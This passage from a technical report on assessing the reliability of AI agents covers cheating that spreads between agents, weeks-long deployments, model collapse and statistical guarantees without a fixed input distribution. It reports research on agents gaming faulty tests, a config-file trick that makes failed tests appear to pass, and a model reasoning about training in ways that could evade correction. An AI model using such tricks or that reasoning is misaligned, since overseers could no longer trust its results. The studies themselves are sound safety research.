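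*SpecBench* (2026) compares a score that the agent can see with a hidden score that better measures what the developer wants. The gap between them widened as agents made more rounds of improvements, and asking agents to critique their work did not reliably narrow it. A tester who relied on the visible score would therefore underestimate the failure rate by more after each round.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

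When several agents share their work, one agent's shortcut can become part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

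Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Code that passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted" in this record. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then planted cheats in the record to check that they caused the difference. When agents could see one accepted cheat, the share that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. The starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna was already high, apparently because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat.

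The agents' weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout, so the cheating rate depended on what agents found in the record. If a share s of demands arrives with an accepted cheat in view, the overall rate is

0.94 · s + 0.04 · (1 − s)

or 13% when s is 0.1 and 49% when s is 0.5. The agents' earlier submissions determine s, so a test of agents working alone cannot supply it.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better than only rejecting them, and Vaid suggests studying this.

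Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

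Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found earlier Claude models more susceptible in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models, which learned to fool the software that runs tests, then showed the resulting code to other models as a reference. One trick was a configuration file that makes failed tests appear to pass. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

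Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's work. Suppose every agent sees k pieces of code that passed the tests, and a small share x of all such code contains the trick. About kx of the agents see one copy of it, and a fraction θ of those use it themselves. If agents that see no trick solve the problem honestly with probability u, the share of passing code with the trick at the next step is roughly

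(kθ / u) · x

The trick spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, much like the branching ratio for market events. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.56 on easy problems that agents solve 90% of the time (u = 0.9) and 1.67 on hard ones that they solve 30% of the time (u = 0.3).

The experiments fit this calculation. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the trick. But on hard problems it persisted in several chains after its original source was gone, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one trick became more common along the chain. An assessor who tested a team of agents only on easy problems could miss the danger entirely.

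### Agents that run for weeks

*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays several weeks of past events to agents with continuing duties, such as sending a daily digest. One agent, based on Claude Haiku, worked normally for the first week and then slept for three weeks. A one-week test would have missed this failure, and so would a count of failures per event handled, since a sleeping agent handles no events.

In real deployments, failures can also be hard to notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, most of which kept passing during the incidents. Users discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output, and some failures went unnoticed for up to 60 days.

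Users are the main judges of whether such an assistant has failed, and they are also part of the closed loop. If good results lead them to check its work less often, fewer failures will be recorded whether or not the assistant has improved. This would be a change in the people around the agent, and these studies have less direct evidence for that channel than for any other.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) instead attributes unreliability mainly to an unpredictable environment that produces inputs unlike the training data, and proposes monitoring for such inputs. This should help when the outside world changes suddenly. It may help less when the agent has gradually made its environment worse. Badly organised code, for example, is common and probably resembles much of what the model learned from.

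### When published output becomes training data

AI systems change their own future inputs most slowly through training, when their output becomes training data for later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly narrow and faulty text. After nine generations, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits. Shumailov and colleagues call this decline *model collapse*.

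Part of the cause is sampling. If a kind of text is so rare that the next training set should contain one example of it on average, there is about a 37% chance that the set contains none. If that happens, the next model cannot learn that kind of text, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output. The same thing happened to the patrol urn when it lost all the balls of one colour. For a reliability assessor, the worry is that a model could lose its ability to handle rare demands while still doing well on common ones.

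Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the old. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the extra error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so that the tenth model has ten times the extra error of the first. If the data accumulate, the multiple is

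1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise contributes only 1/n² to the squared error. Experiments with language, image and molecule models also showed that accumulating data avoided collapse.

In the original study, too, keeping even 10% of the human-written data made the deterioration much milder. Together, these results are convincing evidence that collapse is avoidable, as long as developers still have the original data and keep using it.

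Keeping old data does not remove harmful material that agents have added. Hu and colleagues trained their small models partly on synthetic documents that described how the test software worked, including its weaknesses. They then rewarded the models for passing tests, and all four learned to cheat. When the researchers left out either the documents or the rewards, the resulting agents passed almost no tricks on to others. If agents publish descriptions of such weaknesses and training rewards exploiting them, later models may learn to do so.

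Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models, in tests that did not mention training. In some cases it considered that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when choosing what to do.

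GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so avoid correction. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably developed by trial and error during training, out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward. Their examples show that a model can reason about this loop, but not that the reasoning has changed any later model.

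### What greater capability adds

Agents add little that is new in principle. Thermostats also affect their own inputs, control software can cause irreversible damage, and the mathematics of closed loops applies to all of them. But agents' greater capability makes the loop much harder to test.

An agent can often choose which files to open, which tasks to pass on and when to check for new events. In *ReLiveGym*, agents often set their sleep intervals at the start and kept them for the whole run, so that early choice determined when they noticed every later event. An agent can also lower its failure rate by avoiding hard tasks. If the customer-service assistant handed every hard complaint to a person, its pfd would fall from 0.0021 to 0.0001, though whether that is an improvement depends on whether a handover counts as a failure.

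Agents with wide access can also take more irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending a confidential message. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing permanent loss, the chance of at least one such loss within a year is 31%. Tests that restore every file before each run can measure how often losses occur, but not how the agent later behaves in an environment where files are missing.

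Planning lets a system use its effects on the environment deliberately, as the simulated trading programs did when they created bubbles. An agent that can foresee harm may still cause it. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between whether a model can explain what an action would lead to and how much that knowledge influences what it does. The knowledge may have little influence after a long effort to get past some obstacle. Testing whether an agent can explain consequences would therefore provide poor evidence of how it behaves late in a difficult task.

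Many copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle one demand a day, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. If their failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and more than five fail on fewer than one day in 1,000. If all the copies receive the same input and respond identically, all 1,000 fail on about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average rate is the same, but the second pattern could overwhelm whoever has to deal with the damage. When copies respond identically, testing more of them on the same inputs also provides no more evidence than testing one.

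### Can agents make their surroundings more orderly?

Capable agents can also reorganise code, add tests, repair tools and warn one another about faults. If they do this often enough, their work should become easier and their failure rate should fall.

A two-state Markov chain shows how an agent's long-run failure rate can depend on how often it tidies the code it works in. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of tasks when the code is tidy and on 30% when it is tangled. During each task, tidy code becomes tangled with probability 0.2, and the agent tidies tangled code with probability b. In the long run, the fraction of time the code is tangled is 0.2/(0.2 + b). If b is 0.05, the code is tangled 80% of the time and the failure rate is 25%. If b is 0.6, the code is tangled 25% of the time and the failure rate is about 11%.

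Whether the failure rate rises or falls also depends on the starting point. The agent with b = 0.6 would raise the failure rate from 5% to 11% if it started with tidy code, but would lower it from 30% to 11% if it started with messy code. In *SlopCodeBench*, every agent starts with an empty folder, so there is nothing to tidy at first and the code is more likely to get worse than better. An agent that took over a neglected program might improve it.

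There is some evidence that agents can improve their environment, or at least resist deterioration. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to avoid bloated code, its code improved from the first stage to the last, which happened with no other model. In one of Vaid's experiments with a cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, but only 12 did after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings. *ReLiveGym* found that feedback during a run could make agents' performance more stable. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a persistent agent that diagnosed some of its own problems during a 23-day deployment, but describes its evidence as limited.

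Adding tests helps only if the tests are right. The cheating in Vaid's study began with one wrong test and an automatic label that relied on it. An explicit note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1. An agent that added 100 tests, one of them wrong, could catch many real mistakes but also give later agents a reason to cheat.

The evidence that agents make their environments worse is currently more detailed than the evidence that they improve them, but much of it comes from experiments that planted errors or cheats, or used tasks that agents could pass only by cheating. Such experiments can establish causes, but they are poor at estimating how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. A developer could test directly whether a particular agent improves or worsens its environment. The agent would work on a project for several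 weeks, and then fresh copies of it would attempt the same tasks in both the original project and the altered one. If the copies failed less often in the altered project, the agent had made the project easier to work in.

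## Statistical guarantees that need no fixed input distribution

If an agent keeps changing the files it works in, the demands it receives may never settle into a distribution that an assessor could sample. Some statistical guarantees still hold for any sequence of demands, including one that the system's own actions help to produce. These guarantees are weaker than a claim about the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and most need some other assumption about the environment.

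### A clean record without a fixed profile

Let pₜ be the probability that the system fails on demand t, given everything that happened before it, including the system's own actions. This probability may change from one demand to the next and may depend on the past in any way. Now define

Mₙ = 1{no failure in the first n demands} / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ))

The numerator is 1 if the record is clean and 0 otherwise. (No pₜ may be exactly 1, or the formula would divide by zero.)

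Suppose the system has not failed before demand n. With probability 1 − pₙ it passes, and M grows by a factor of 1/(1 − pₙ). With probability pₙ it fails, and M drops to 0. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the old value of M, so M is a *martingale*. It starts at 1, so its mean is 1 after any number of demands.

If the system gets through n demands without a failure and the product of the terms (1 − pₜ) is 0.01 or less, then M is at least 100. M is never negative and has a mean of 1, so the probability that it is that large is at most 1%. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore also at most 1%.

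For a given average pₜ, the product is largest when all the pₜ are equal. Over 4,602 demands, an average just above 0.001 therefore makes the product at most 0.01. So 4,602 demands without a failure support the claim that the average pₜ is below about 0.001, at 99% confidence. This matches the classical figure, but the derivation doesn't assume a fixed profile or independent demands. It still requires an oracle that detects every failure.

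The 99% means that, however the loop behaves, the chance of both getting a clean record and making a false claim from it is at most 1%. It is not a degree of belief about one system.

### From past demands to future ones

This bound is compatible with Salako and Zhao's finding that a small doubt about independence can ruin the classical bound, because the classical bound concerns the pfd and this one concerns the average pₜ along the path the system took. In their extreme case of perfectly correlated tests, a system with a pfd of 0.1 has p₁ = 0.1, and once it has passed the first test, every later pₜ is 0. The average over 4,602 tests is about 0.00002, so the claim about the average is true, even though a new installation would still fail with probability 0.1.

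The bound covers only the demands in the tested period. To apply it to later demands, the assessor must assume *no deterioration*, meaning that the average pₜ over the future period will be no higher than it was over the tested one. A weaker assumption is that the average may rise, but only up to a limit. If it can at most triple, for example, the bound for the future period is 0.003.

Every statistical method needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose an agent leaves a log file behind after every task, and the disk fills up after 5,000 tasks. The agent passes its first 4,602 tasks with a pₜ of 0, and its record up to then is identical to that of an agent that will never fail. Freezing the agent's weights doesn't help, because the deterioration is in the disk. Evidence against deterioration has to come from outside this record, such as from an inspection of the design or an argument that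 the loop is ergodic and has already settled.

The meaning of pₜ also depends on what counts as "everything that happened before". If that includes the full text of the next request, a deterministic program has a pₜ of either 0 or 1, and a record without failures shows only that every pₜ was 0. An assessor learns something new from the bound only if pₜ is the chance of failure before anyone knows the next request.

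### When some demands fail

*Ville's inequality* extends the argument from one moment to all moments. It applies to any quantity that is never negative and never rises on average (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025, *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*). If the quantity starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An assessor can therefore check the record after every demand and stop testing at any time. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because someone who keeps recomputing a 99% interval after every demand will eventually get one that misses the true value.

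*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a *confidence sequence* as a series of confidence intervals that remains valid however long the series runs. At the 99% level, there is at least a 99% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value.

A simple one for counting failures uses the quantity

exp(0.632 · (p₁ + … + pₙ) − N)

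where N is the number of failures in the first n demands. A demand with failure probability p multiplies e^(−N) by 1 − 0.632p on average, which is never more than e^(−0.632p), so the whole quantity never rises on average. By Ville's inequality it stays below 100 forever with a probability of at least 99%, and rearranging gives

average pₜ ≤ (7.3 + 1.6N) / n

For example, after ten failures in 20,000 demands, the observed failure rate is 0.0005 and the upper bound is about 0.0012. With no failures in 4,602 demands, the upper bound is 0.0016, slightly higher than the bound from the formula designed for failure-free records.

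Chugg and Ramdas give a more general formula for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that an agent completed. The scores can depend on one another, and their expected value can drift. But the formula covers only the average so far, so forecasts still need the assumption that performance will not deteriorate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) likewise describes its own version as covering the average conditional mean "thus far".

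The same mathematics can provide an alarm. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) treat monitoring as a bet against the claim that pₜ never exceeds a limit ε. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each demand multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ sets the size of the bet. While the claim is true, the money never grows on average, so it reaches 100 with a probability of at most 1%. Suppose ε is 0.001 and λ is 9. Each failure then multiplies the money by about 10, and each success by 0.991. If the true failure rate is 0.01 from the start, the money reaches 100 after about 330 demands at its average rate of growth, with about three failures along the way.

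After the system has performed well for a long time, the bettor has almost nothing left, so the alarm is slow to go off. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes one remedy, starting a separate test at every time step and raising the alarm as soon as any test does. Timans and colleagues also describe the reverse test, which can certify that the risk is low only if the data are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

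### Adaptive conformal inference

*Conformal prediction* gives each prediction a set of possible answers wide enough to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the basic version, a developer measures the model's errors on past cases, then makes each new set wide enough that it would have contained the true answer in 90% of those cases. This works if the past and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. A closed loop usually violates this condition because later cases depend on earlier answers.

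Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the condition by adjusting the sets as results come in. Let α be the target error rate, and let errₜ be 1 if the set at step t missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. The method keeps a working error rate αₜ, which it updates after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

αₜ falls after a miss, which widens the next set, and rises slightly after a hit, which narrows it. γ is the step size.

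For any sequence of data whatsoever, the average error rate after T steps satisfies

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof uses only the update rule. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls. αₜ therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each step moves αₜ by γ times the difference between the target and the result, the sum of those differences is bounded by a fixed amount.

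With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 181/T:

| Predictions | Guaranteed range for the average error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% to 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% to 11.8% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% to 10.2% |

The guarantee does not depend on where the data come from, so it also covers data that the system helped to produce. But it requires someone to supply the true answer after every prediction.

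Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary prediction sets often missed the true value for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% coverage. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the ordinary method failed on them. The adaptive method performed well on all 12.

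The method works much less well for rare failures. With a target of one error in 1,000 and the same step size, a single miss moves αₜ from 0.001 to about −0.004, and each hit then adds back only 0.000005. For roughly the next 800 demands, the method rules out no outcome. A step size below 0.001 would avoid this after a single miss, but then it takes at least a million demands for the bound to put the error rate within 0.001 of the target.

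A method can also meet its long-run error target while giving useless answers. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that ignores the data. It gives the largest possible set 90% of the time and the smallest possible set, which misses, the other 10%, so its long-run error rate exactly matches a 10% target.

Holding the average close to its target makes some prediction sets worse even when the data are well behaved. Suppose a perfect method has a 10% chance of error at every step. In a million steps it would make about 100,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 300. But the bound above allows a deviation of at most 181, so to stay within it, adaptive conformal inference must sometimes make its sets too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this problem goes away,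 apart from constant factors, if the permitted deviation in the number of errors grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. They also give a method that achieves this.

### Shifts that the learning system causes

Adaptive conformal inference corrects itself only after errors. But if a developer knows how a learning system chooses its next cases, they can correct for the resulting shift in inputs in advance.

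*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction sets are valid for essentially any joint distribution if each ordering of the data is weighted by its probability, instead of all orderings being treated as equally probable. In general, the calculation is infeasible because it requires the joint distribution, which is usually unknown, and because the number of orderings grows so quickly that twenty past cases and one new one have about 5 × 10¹⁹.

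The calculation becomes manageable if the system influences which cases come up but not the right answer to each case. In one experiment, a model repeatedly chose a protein to measure, favouring those with high predicted scores. The researchers knew the probability of each choice because they had programmed it, and a protein's properties don't depend on which proteins the model chose earlier. With an approximation that goes back only a few steps, the weighted sets kept their target coverage over up to ten rounds, while standard methods fell below it, though some of the weighted sets were infinitely wide. In another experiment, a model chose its own training examples over 70 steps. Adaptive conformal inference also lost coverage there, while the weighted method maintained it.

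People are less convenient than proteins, because a recommender's past choices can change the right answer to "will they like it?"

A related method limits how far a new version of an agent may depart from an old version known to be safe. If no action is more than five times as likely under the new version as under the old, then on the same requests the new version can fail at most five times as often. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a changed mix of demands uses the same idea. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use the old version's records to work out how large this likelihood ratio can be while keeping risk within the user's limit.

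They assume the environment stays the same. The ratio can also grow quickly over a long task. If each of 100 actions is up to 1.05 times as likely as before, the whole sequence can be 131 times as likely.

### Loosening a threshold in small steps

If people react to a system in unknown ways, a developer can start with the safest setting and relax it gradually. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a bank that uses a model to approve loans automatically. At the safest threshold, λ = 1, staff review every application and the model makes no errors. Lower thresholds let the model approve more applicants by itself, and applicants respond by making themselves look more creditworthy.

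In each round the bank collects data under its current threshold and considers a lower one. It estimates the risk at the lower threshold as

error on the current data + margin for sampling error + τ · (reduction in λ)

The last term accounts for people's reactions. The bank moves to the lowest threshold at which this total is within the risk limit, collects new data there, and repeats until the improvement is too small to matter. Li and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the true risk stays within the limit at every threshold the bank uses.

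The proof requires τ to be at least as large as the true strength of people's reactions, which the bank has to judge from experience. The proof also assumes that the data depend only on the current threshold, which is false if applicants adapt slowly.

In a simulation with real credit records, Li and colleagues set a limit of 30% on the share of all applicants whom the model approved and who then fell seriously behind on payments. Risk stayed within this limit when τ was as large as the theorem requires, and also for some smaller values.

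A reliability target of 0.001 would be far harder to meet. The reaction term alone must not exceed the risk limit, so no step can be larger than the limit divided by τ, the strength of the reaction. In the simulation, τ was at most about 1.4, which allows steps of up to 0.21. With the same τ and a limit of 0.001, the largest step is 0.0007, so lowering the threshold by 0.5 would take at least 700 rounds, each with a fresh sample. Sometimes the method never leaves the safest threshold.

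### Why a pilot group can mislead

Developers often try a system on a small group before releasing it to everyone. Suppose a navigation app tells 1% of a city's drivers that a side road is faster. The road stays clear, so the forecast is correct. When all the drivers get the same advice, the side road jams. More data from the pilot would only make the developer more confident, wrongly, that the forecast will hold after the full release.

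*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how wrong such conclusions can be when a model changes the sample it learns from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the sample reacts in ways that make the model's predictions come true, while the population reacts in ways that make them false.

If only the sample reacts to the predictions, the bound on the model's extra error has a term that grows with m/n, the share of the n sampled people whose data changed as a result. Collecting more data shrinks the bound to zero only if that share also shrinks to zero. Retraining on the altered sample loosens the bound further, and when reactions are strong, the relevant term grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds. If the population reacts too, the bound must also account for that. Rodemann and colleagues estimate the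 size of the population's reaction from the sample, which assumes that about the same share of people respond in both.

One illustration of the theory uses German employment records. An employment agency might predict who will stay unemployed and send those people on training courses, which change the outcome. Among 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed entry in their records 14 days later. Although few records changed, these changes account for 0.29 of the resulting bound of 0.30 on the extra error, and sampling error accounts for the other 0.01. The bound is measured in logistic loss, on which a model that always answered "50%" would score 0.69, so 0.30 is a large allowance. In a partly simulated version, the bound loosened as the agency sent more people on courses.

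The practical advice is to release the model trained before anyone had reacted, and to use the later, altered samples to estimate how strongly people respond. The theorems require a smooth, strongly convex loss, so they do not apply directly to a count of failures.

### The worst profile the system could bring about

A different approach sets aside the question of how people will react and calculates the failure rate under the worst profile that could arise:

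worst-case pfd = max over P in S of Σ P(x) · fail(x)

S is the set of profiles the system could bring about. Rodemann and colleagues take a maximum of this kind over all distributions within a certain distance of the original.

The result depends almost entirely on S. For the customer-service assistant, the worst-case pfd is 0.0021 if hard demands cannot exceed 20% of the total, and 0.01 if there is no limit on their share. If S includes a profile consisting entirely of one demand that the assistant always gets wrong, the worst-case pfd is 1.

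An engineer can sometimes enforce a limit instead of guessing it. The company could send hard complaints to human staff whenever they exceed a fifth of the day's demands. The limit then holds however customers react, provided the sorting software recognises the hard complaints. Unlike the martingale bound, a worst-case bound covers future demands. However, it requires the assessor to know the limits of what the environment can do, and assumes that the failure rate within each kind of demand stays the same.

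### Sets of states that the system never leaves

Control engineers sometimes prove that a system which starts in a safe set of states will stay there. They choose a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and let the controller take only actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) · h(present state)

where c is between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. Engineers call h a *control barrier function*.

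The agent that filled its disk with log files could have used this rule. Let h be the free disk space, and let each task use at most a tenth of what is left. The disk then never fills up, regardless of which tasks arrive or in what order. This assumes that no other program writes to the disk and that the agent forecasts its disk use correctly. If a forecast can be too low by up to r gigabytes, the agent must keep its planned use at least r gigabytes below the one-tenth limit. Once free space falls below 10r gigabytes, the agent has to delete something before it can take on another task.

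So the proof needs a reliable value of r, and in a closed loop r may depend on the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this dependence makes a new controller unsafe. The controller has to keep a number x from falling below 0. Its model predicts that positive commands raise x, when in fact they lower it. An old controller always gave the same negative command, so x kept rising and every run was safe. Engineers measure the model's error in those runs, choose a margin that covers the error in 90% of them, and build it into the new controller. To keep x above 0 by that margin, the new controller gives large positive commands, which push x below 0 in every run.

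Their remedy is to change the controller in stages and add an allowance to r for how much the error could grow with each change. The allowance is much like the reaction term in performative risk control, and also requires a known limit on how strongly behaviour can change. They prove that, with high confidence, at least a chosen share of runs stays in the safe set. The guarantee covers runs of a fixed length, and the allowance given by the standard formula grows exponentially with that length. Proving that the system *never* leaves the set requires a bound on the model's error that holds everywhere and at all times.

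### When one failure is irreversible

Suppose an agent completes 4,602 tasks without destroying any data. The martingale argument supports the claim that the product of the terms (1 − pₜ) is above 0.01. This would be true even if one task had a 98% chance of destroying the company's only customer database and the other tasks carried no risk. The average pₜ would be only about 0.0002 despite that task. An agent that once ran a reckless command and got lucky can therefore have the same record as one that was always careful.

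Adaptive conformal inference is even less suitable, because it widens its prediction sets after a mistake, and here the first mistake is the one that matters. Its guarantee applies to the long-run average error rate, which is of little use to an owner who cannot tolerate the errors that come before it.

For irreversible failures, the owner needs a limit on the total probability of failure over the system's life. If an agent will take a million actions and the owner accepts a 1% chance of permanent loss, the average pₜ has to be about one in 100 million. By the rule of 4.6/p, demonstrating that would take 460 million actions without a loss, and applying the result to the next million actions would require assuming that the agent does not deteriorate.

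Proofs about safe sets suit this problem better, because they can rule out a loss at every step instead of limiting its average frequency. If the agent has no permission to write to the backup, no sequence of requests or mistakes can lead it to delete the backup through its ordinary tools. The remaining risk is that an assumption is false, for example because a colleague gives the agent an administrator's password. If an assessor is only 99% sure that the assumptions hold, the proof alone cannot justify putting the chance of losing the backup below 1%.

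## How a reliability claim for an AI agent can be worded

Guarantees that hold for any sequence of demands cover only past demands, unless the assessor adds an assumption about the future. Any claim about an AI agent's failure rate therefore has to include such assumptions. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether anyone can do this yet.

### The dispute over agents' operational profiles

A classical failure rate requires a definition of failure, a distribution of demands and stated operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that agents currently lack all three. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, which makes it unclear whether it failed. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, and the software, data and users around it keep changing.

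The paper proposes measuring an agent's behaviour now and formalising later, as early software engineers counted defects before they had mature models. Its 12 measures cover consistency, robustness to disturbances, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety. To measure consistency of outcomes, testers run every task several times, find the share p of successful runs for each task, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks and scores 1. The other has a 10% chance of failing any task and scores 0.64. Users could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail on any task. The failure rate alone would not show this difference.

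Zhao's paper, from November 2026, amounts to a reply. The objections mostly concern agents in general, whereas Zhao would state a failure rate only for named users, a particular version of the service and a limited period. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company will use a customer-support model for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company does not accept the model. (If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, about 1,400 independent conversations would bring the bound down to 2.5%.)

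Narrowing the claim is a good answer to the objection that agents meet too many kinds of demand, but it helps less when the demands depend on what the agent has already done. Zhao's example largely avoids that problem because the model cannot change customers' accounts and its context is cleared between tasks.

When a product changes, engineers already number the new version, test it, and compare failures before and after. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI systems, which may also change. It would treat every update that a self-improving system keeps as a repair and handle it this way, with a person confirming the consequential ones. Evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, its reference documents or its tools change.

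This routine covers changes that an agent makes to itself. But if saved notes count as updates, an agent that writes a note after every task becomes a new version each time, and no version lasts long enough for anyone to test properly. Comparing versions by their failure counts can also mislead, because people may give a better version harder work.

None of these positions fully accounts for a profile that the agent changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists the drift of an agent's memory and files as an open question, and Zhao leaves agents to later research. Pan and colleagues describe a model in which one component's errors raise the error rate of others, which could suit the problem. But they applied it to simulated driving sensors, and they know of no field records that would let anyone fit it to agents. Zhao still has the stronger argument on the principle, since a distribution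 can exist once someone specifies the unit and the conditions tightly enough, but the sceptics are right that no such specification exists for agents in general.

### Four forms of claim

The wording of a claim determines which assumptions it needs.

| Form | Example | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Per episode, with a verified reset | Fewer than 1% of tasks end in serious failure when each starts from a restored state | Anything that survives the reset, such as a saved note |
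| Per hour, in a stated environment for a stated period | Fewer than one serious failure per 1,000 hours in this repository during the first 30 days | Use after day 30, a new tool or a different repository |
| Long-run rate | In the long run, one task in 1,000 fails | Retraining, irreversible damage, or copies that settle at different rates |
| Bound over a set of profiles | Fewer than 1% of tasks fail while hard tasks make up at most 35% of the total | A larger share of hard tasks, or a kind of task missing from the tests |

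A per-episode claim needs evidence that the reset works. *No Reset* (2026) points out that standard tests of agents reset the session between tasks, while assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep their history, files and memory. Scores from those tests therefore support a per-episode claim only if people also reset the agent between tasks when they use it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, identifies five that treat every task as independent and five that keep memory between sessions.

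Resetting an agent with memory requires restoring its memory as well as its code. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), version control lets coding agents roll back their code, but their memory systems do not use it. A tester could compare every file and saved note with the original before each episode. The tester could also run the same tasks in several orders, because a failure rate that depends on the order suggests that something survived the reset.

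The episodes must also contain different tasks. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three AI models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals and took a majority vote. Each model read each chemical's page ten times. The researchers' estimates of the voting system's failure probability ranged from 3.6% to 6.2% when they treated every run as separate evidence, and from 4.8% to 40.7% when they counted each chemical once.

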